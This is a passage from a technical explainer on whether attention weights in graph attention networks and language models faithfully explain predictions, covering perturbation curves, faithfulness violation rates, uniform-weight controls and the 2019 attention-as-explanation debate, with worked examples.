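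Suppose this node has eight red neighbours, two blue, one green and one violet, and its edges are ranked by second-layer attention. Deleting the green edge flips the prediction. Deleting any six of the other edges doesn't change it, because at least as many red neighbours as blue remain. The attention ranking therefore passes both halves of the test perfectly, even though nothing in it shows that the label depends on the red and blue neighbours.

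These experiments did not find a trained GAT that does this, and it would be harder to hide with first-layer weights, since they belong to the layer that compares the colours. The extension test could detect it. Keeping the green edge and adding back each of the other 11 with probability one half leaves more blue than red about 1% of the time. Testing fifty such subsets would therefore detect the behaviour at this node about 40% of the time, and testing more would make detection more likely.

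## What a pass shows about attention as an explanation

If the two curves separate and the controls hold, deleting high-weight edges does more damage than deleting random edges or shuffled neighbours. This means that, on average over this dataset and for this kind of deletion, the model depends more on edges with large attention weights than on edges with small ones.

*Learning visual representations for compositional analysis of artworks and photographs* (2026) reports a result of this kind. Its model divides a picture into regions, which serve as nodes, and uses a GAT to predict how the picture is composed. The researchers removed regions in decreasing order of outgoing attention, in increasing order, and in random order. Confidence fell fastest when high-attention regions were removed first and slowest when low-attention regions were removed first. The area between the high-attention and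 random curves was 0.145, and that between the random and low-attention curves was 0.104. They conclude that regions with more attention are, on average, more important to the prediction.

People who explain a prediction by its attention weights usually want to claim more than a pass shows, namely that a certain neighbour supported the prediction and was the main reason for it. Several known weaknesses of attention can make such claims false, and the curves detect only some of these weaknesses.

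### Neighbours that count against the prediction

Attention weights are always positive, so a large weight can fall on a neighbour whose message opposes the prediction. For example, a node in a one-layer model might have five neighbours with weights of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, and messages of −0.5, +1, +1, −1 and −1. The output is 0.05, so the model predicts class A. Deleting the edge with the largest weight raises the output to 0.29. Deleting the next edge as well lowers it to −0.11 and flips the prediction. Deleting only the two edges with the smallest weights doesn't change the prediction.

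At r = 0.4, this node passes both halves of the test, but the model chose class A despite the top neighbour, not because of it.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this happens in models for text and images. Their test takes the input with the largest explanation weight, $x^*$, removes it, and calculates the fall in confidence:

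$$\Delta C = f(x)_{\hat{y}} - f(x \setminus x^*)_{\hat{y}}$$

Here $f(x)_{\hat{y}}$ is the model's confidence in its original prediction. A violation occurs when the explanation weight and ΔC have opposite signs. For attention, this means that removing the input with the most attention made the model more confident.

The results are averages over three ways of removing an input. The table gives the share of violations for attention weights alone and for attention weights multiplied by a gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as the attention weight changes.

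| Explanation | Yelp reviews | AG News | Questions about pictures (VQA 2.0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Weight × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Weight × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |
| Weight × size of gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

In the picture task, the region with the most attention opposed the model's answer 40% of the time. Using only the size of the gradient keeps every explanation weight positive, so the improvement in the last row must come from choosing a different top input. Attention was therefore often misleading about which input mattered, as well as about whether that input supported or opposed the answer.

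Perturbation curves are poor at detecting this problem. Retention doesn't change when a deletion makes the model more confident, and in a curve of average confidence, a fall at one node can cancel out a rise at another. Liu and colleagues found that standard deletion scores, including comprehensiveness and sufficiency, were nearly the same for explanations with and without violations. They suggest this is because the scores are calculated by removing many inputs together, and the inputs ranked just below the top one usually do support the prediction.

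The negative curve can help, as in Cui and colleagues' zebra experiment, where it clearly separated the two methods despite their very similar positive curves. But an attention ranking can't use the sign of an edge's effect to place opposing edges at the bottom, and in the example above the opposing edge is at the top.

A direct check on a graph is to delete each node's top edge alone and count how often confidence in the original prediction rises. If it often does, multiplying each weight by its gradient may give a better explanation. In the one-layer example, this product is the edge's weight times its message, so the five scores are −0.15, +0.25, +0.20, −0.15 and −0.10, which have the correct signs and add up to the output. In models with several layers, the product is only an approximation. Liu and colleagues found that violations became more common with more layers for almost every explanation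 method they tried.

### Large weights on small messages

An edge with an attention weight of 0.5 adds almost nothing to a node's output if its message is close to zero. Suppose the node's other edges contribute a total of 0.3. Suppressing the large-weight edge leaves the output at 0.3. Deleting it from the graph raises the output to 0.6 because the other weights double, but the prediction stays the same in both cases.

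If many top-ranked edges are like this, we can detect the problem because the positive curve will be flatter than it should be. But redundant edges also flatten that curve, so we can't identify the cause from the curves.

If the ranking by weight times message length gives a much steeper positive curve than the raw weights do, the raw weights were misleading because they ignored the messages. Kobayashi and colleagues proposed this correction in 2020, and *Order in the Court* (2021) lists it among several that followed the debate about attention in language models.

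Message length doesn't show whether a message supports or opposes a prediction, since a length is never negative. When Liu and colleagues multiplied attention weights by the length of the input vectors, the explanations did about as badly on the violation test as raw attention. Length can also overstate importance. In a model's last layer, a message that adds 5 to the score of every class is long but has no effect on the prediction.

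### Predictions that don't come from the neighbours

A model can also predict from a node's own features, using self-loops or skip connections. For example, 900 of the 1,000 nodes in a base set might keep their predictions without any edges, while attention ranks the neighbours perfectly at the other 100. Deleting the highest-ranked edges then lowers retention to 0.90, and deleting the lowest-ranked edges leaves it at 1.

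These curves separate, and they could also pass the control that shuffles weights within neighbourhoods. But for nine nodes in ten, the model would have made the same prediction with no neighbours at all, so highlighting a neighbour is misleading. The positive curve never falls below 0.90, which is a warning sign of this problem.

Deleting every edge gives a rough estimate of how many predictions depend on the neighbours, although a graph without edges may be unlike the training data. It also helps to run the opposite test, which keeps the edges but gives each target node another node's features. If most predictions stay the same when all edges are deleted but change when the features are replaced, attention over neighbours explains little of what the model does.

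Self-attention can hint at how much a model relies on information from neighbours. In El and colleagues' transformers that favoured nearby nodes, nodes attended mainly to themselves, especially in two-layer models. The researchers suggest that these models may rely on node features instead of collecting much information from neighbours. But a large self-attention weight in the second layer doesn't prove this, because by then a node's own vector contains what it received from its neighbours in the first layer. Only an intervention can show how much skip connections matter.

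### One set of weights for every class

A GAT computes the same attention weights whichever class we want to explain. Suppose a node has two neighbours, X with a weight of 0.6 and Y with a weight of 0.4. Their messages add to the scores of three classes:

| | Class A | Class B | Class C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message from X | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Message from Y | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | 2.6 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

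The model predicts class A. X alone makes A score higher than B, because Y's message contributes equally to both scores. Y alone makes A score higher than C. A single ranking that puts X above Y is therefore right for the first comparison and wrong for the second.

Path-based scores such as GAtt resolve Ying and colleagues' objection that an edge has the same weight for every target node. They don't solve the problem of classes, because they still use only the attention weights.

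Cui and colleagues gave an example of what a class-specific explanation can reveal. An image labelled "kite" showed a bird that their vision model identified as a bald eagle. They used gradients of the difference between the two class scores to find which parts of the picture favoured each class. The bird's white head, the best-known feature of a bald eagle, counted towards "kite". They then found many bald eagles among the training pictures labelled as kites. They excluded attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights across layers, from their comparison on pictures with two animals because it can't distinguish between classes.

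Ordinary retention curves don't show this limit, since they record only whether the model still predicts the same class. A researcher can easily record which class replaces it, and can also plot the difference in score between the originally predicted class and one chosen rival as edges are removed. If the same attention ranking gives a steep curve against one rival and a flat curve against another, it doesn't explain both comparisons equally well.

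### One node's explanation

Passing the test on average doesn't show that the explanation for any particular node is right. Suppose that deleting each node's top-ranked edge changes 300 of 1,000 predictions, while deleting a random edge at each node changes 100. The attention ranking is clearly better than chance, but the other 700 predictions stay the same without the edge that was supposed to explain them.

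Tests that use one ranking for the whole graph are even less informative about individual nodes. By r = 0.2, a node may have lost both its own top edge and edges two steps away. Either loss could have changed its prediction, so the change doesn't show that its top neighbour mattered.

To explain one prediction, it is better to measure the effect of each edge alone. For a node with five incoming edges, this needs only five runs of the model. It shows whether the top edge causes the largest fall in confidence, and whether that edge supports or opposes the prediction.

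Repeating this at many nodes shows how often the edge with the most attention is also the most important. For nodes with five edges, guessing would be right 20% of the time. A ranking that is right 45% of the time could produce well-separated curves and still be wrong at most nodes.

### The debate in language models

Even a correct explanation may not be the only one. If the model could make the same prediction with quite different attention weights, it isn't obvious why its actual weights should count as the reason. Language model researchers began a long argument about this in 2019. Their experiments are relevant to graphs because the models they tested combine the words of a text much as a GAT combines a node's neighbours.

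Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, studied models that read a text in both directions with a recurrent network, then average the resulting word vectors, weighted by attention. They compared each word's attention weight with two other measures of its importance: the gradient of the output, and how much the output changed when the word was removed. On a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means the same order, the average correlation with gradients was between 0.08 and 0.47. The average rose to between 0.48 and 0.84 when they replaced the recurrent network with a simple layer that processes each word separately.

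They suspected that the recurrent network caused the difference. It mixes information from the whole text into every word's vector, so a large weight on that vector isn't necessarily a large weight on that word. Stacked graph layers have the same problem, because after one layer a neighbour's vector also contains information from its own neighbours. First-layer attention weights are closer to being weights on the neighbours themselves.

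Jain and Wallace then kept the word vectors fixed and changed the weights. Shuffling the weights often had little effect on the output, even when one word had received most of the attention. They also searched for weights as different as possible from the originals that gave nearly the same output. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", but the model gave a 0.01 probability of a positive review in both cases. They concluded that people should not use attention to show which words are responsible for a prediction.

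One exception was a task that used hospital records to identify patients with diabetes. Changing the attention did change the output for patients the model identified as diabetic. Jain and Wallace suggest that a few specific words were enough to identify these cases. For the other patients, very different attention weights gave the same answer. This is a good reason to plot perturbation curves separately for each predicted class.

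Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, ran an experiment closer to the perturbation test. They set the largest attention weight to zero, rescaled the others, and checked whether the model's decision changed, then did the same with a randomly chosen weight. The results for single weights tentatively favoured attention, but in the vast majority of cases removing the largest weight did not change the decision. As with a flat positive curve, this could mean either that the weight was misleading or that the other words were enough to produce the same decision.

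Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that Jain and Wallace had too much freedom because they chose new attention weights separately for each text. A trained model computes its weights with parameters it learned along with all its others, and nobody had shown that such a model could produce the weights Jain and Wallace chose. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention offers one of several possible explanations, so finding another does not make it false.

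They proposed four tests, one of which was to retrain the model with equal attention on every word. The F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell from 0.775 to 0.706 on the diabetes task and from 0.902 to 0.879 on film reviews, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News. They dropped the two news datasets from the rest of the study, arguing that "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

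Another test compared eight models trained from different random seeds. On short film-review sentences, the models had similar attention weights. For patients without diabetes, the weights varied a lot between models, so it was less surprising that Jain and Wallace had found very different weights that gave the same result.

Their third test used attention weights to guide a simpler model that looked at each word separately. They fixed the weights in advance and trained only the rest of the simple model. The F1 scores were

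| Weights given to the simple model | Diabetes | Anemia | Short film reviews | Long film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Weights it learned itself | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Weights from the original model | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Weights from an adversarial model | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The last row comes from their fourth test, in which they trained whole models to match the original's predictions while attending to different words. This worked to some extent on all four datasets. On the long film reviews, one such model scored 0.906 although its attention differed from the original's by 0.405, out of a maximum of about 0.69. But the alternative attention weights were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found, and they were usually much worse guides for the simple model.

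Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that trained attention contains useful information about which words matter for the task. This doesn't quite show that attention is faithful to the original model, because the simple model might use words that the original attended to but barely relied on. The adversarial models are similarly limited as evidence against attention. Each has its own parameters, so its attention weights could differ from the original model's while both sets are faithful to their own models.

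Neither side won outright, and Wiegreffe and Pinter accepted that their adversarial models are a problem for anyone who treats attention as the one true explanation. Later work mainly clarified what counts as evidence. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) describes a shift from visualising attention patterns to separating plausibility from faithfulness, and then to testing explanations by intervening in the model. *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026) takes this last approach with text-generating models, moving 16% to 24% of their attention and checking whether their behaviour changes as predicted. *Concept Graph Convolutions* (2026) still describes the use of attention to explain graph models as contested.

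### Different explanations that pass equally well

Perturbation curves can't show that an explanation is unique, since two different rankings can produce the same curves. *Two Black Boxes, One Solver* (2026) reports a similar result for three gradient-based explanation methods, tested on neural networks that plan delivery routes. Changing the input that each method ranked highest changed the model's decision almost equally often, with average rates within 0.02 of one another, but the methods disagreed about which family of inputs to highlight.

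The same study shows why the untrained-model control matters. Changing the top-ranked input altered the decisions of the trained graph models 3.5 to 4.2 times as often as those of untrained models with random parameters. For an attention-based model, the ratio was only about 1.7, so more of its apparent success came from the architecture.

A researcher can look for alternative explanations by comparing the edges that attention and a gradient method rank highest in the same model. If the top edges differ but the curves are equally good, it would be wrong to call either set of edges the reason for the predictions. Deleting both sets together would show whether they can replace each other.

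### Replacing attention with uniform weights

Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with equal weights is easy to run on a graph. At each node, the researcher gives every incoming edge, including the self-loop, the same weight. Training a new model with equal weights shows whether the task needs learned attention. Putting equal weights into the existing model, without retraining, shows whether that model's predictions depend on the differences between its attention weights.

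El and colleagues ran a comparison close to the retrained version. Two of their models received messages only from neighbours, one using learned attention and the other the fixed weights of a GCN. With one layer and one head, both models had an accuracy of 0.85 on Cora, while on Citeseer the fixed weights scored 0.75 and learned attention 0.74. These small differences are consistent with the nearly uniform attention that GATs learn on citation graphs. Learned attention made much more difference on two networks of Wikipedia articles, raising accuracy from 0.45 to 0.57 on Chameleon and from 0.31 to 0.40 on Squirrel.

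The perturbation curves may separate even if uniform weights leave the predictions unchanged. Suppose a node has two neighbours with weights of 0.7 and 0.3 and messages of +1 and −0.2, and a positive output means class A. The output is 0.64, and uniform weights would lower it to 0.40, which is still class A. Deleting the higher-weight edge flips the prediction, but deleting the other doesn't. The attention ranking correctly places the neighbour that matters first, even though the prediction doesn't depend on the weights being unequal.

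The curves test whether edges with high attention are important, and the uniform test shows whether differences in attention contribute to the prediction. A claim that "the model chose this class because it paid more attention to this paper" needs support from both tests.

### Similar accuracy, different attention patterns

Graph transformers also allow alternative explanations. El and colleagues found that on graphs where linked nodes usually belong to different classes, models could be about equally accurate while attending to very different nodes. On Texas, a graph of 183 university web pages, a one-layer model with two heads averaged 0.78 accuracy whether it favoured nearby pages or could attend freely to any page.

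To compare attention with the input graph, El and colleagues kept only the largest attention weights, about as many as the graph had edges. On Texas, these weights matched the real edges with an F1 score of 58% for the model that favoured nearby pages and 1% for the unrestricted model. Across all seven datasets and every configuration, the unrestricted models scored below 4%. In these models, a few nodes received attention from almost all the others. El and colleagues suggest that the models classify each node by comparing it with these reference nodes, but they did not test this.

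An unrestricted model may really use distant nodes, so its attention can be faithful even if it matches the input graph poorly. Models with equal accuracy can also make different predictions, and the Texas test set had only about 55 pages. The results do show that high accuracy doesn't guarantee that a model uses the graph as a person would expect. If a model's attention falls mostly on pairs of nodes with no edge to delete, the closest substitute for the perturbation test is to mask those pairs in the attention layer, once from the highest weight down and once from the lowest weight up.

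### Attention patterns and the effect of removing heads

Combining several heads into one edge ranking can also give too much weight to heads that hardly matter. *DARTS-GT* (Chakraborty and Minary, 2025) measured the importance of each head in graph transformers by setting its output to zero and recording the increase in the model's error. It compared each head's importance with how concentrated its attention was, since people tend to notice heads that focus on a few nodes.

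For one model on a dataset of peptides, the correlation between the spread of a head's attention and its importance, calculated separately for each test graph, had a median of 0.167. Heads with more spread-out attention were therefore, if anything, slightly more important. The correlations ranged from −1 to +1, with a standard deviation of 0.437. Some of that variation is probably noise, because correlations based on only ten heads would have a standard deviation of about 0.33 by chance.

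For one peptide, the most important head's attention pattern also differed between two models. In a standard graph transformer, that head spread its attention over many nodes, and removing it increased the prediction error by 0.262. Removing a head that concentrated on one node increased the error by only 0.188. In GraphGPS, another graph transformer, the most important head had concentrated attention.

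Chakraborty and Minary conclude that you can't tell which heads matter from how their attention patterns look. The evidence supports this for the model they studied in detail, but it does not show that large weights within an important head point to the wrong nodes. For perturbation curves, this means that heads should be checked before they are averaged. A head whose removal has no effect should count less than one the model depends on. Weighting each head by its measured effect and running the curves again would show whether the heads with no effect were making the ranking worse.

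### Where attention does well

Many of the worst results in these studies come from raw attention weights, and fairly simple processing of the weights can improve them. Shin and colleagues' path-based scores were far better than plain averages of the same weights. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, multiplying attention by its gradient cut violations on Yelp reviews from 31% to 2%.

Part of that improvement comes from the gradient, but attention seems to contribute too. Methods that combined attention with gradients did better than methods that used only input gradients on almost all the models and datasets that Liu and colleagues tested. Integrated gradients, one of the input-gradient methods, had violation rates of 4% on one model and 23% on another.

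Training a model to concentrate its attention might also help. *Evaluating and Improving Graph-based Explanation Methods for Multi-Agent Coordination* (2025) argues that uniform attention makes the highlighted part of a graph as similar as possible to the rest. Less uniform attention should make the two parts more different, which is likely to improve both fidelity scores. This argument doesn't address whether attention has picked the right part, so a model trained this way still needs the perturbation test.

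For a trained GAT, the fairest test of what attention contributes is to calculate weight times gradient twice, once with the learned weights and once with uniform weights, using the original model's gradients both times. If both rankings give the same curves, the result comes entirely from the gradients. If the learned weights give a steeper positive curve and a flatter negative one, attention adds information about which neighbours the model uses.
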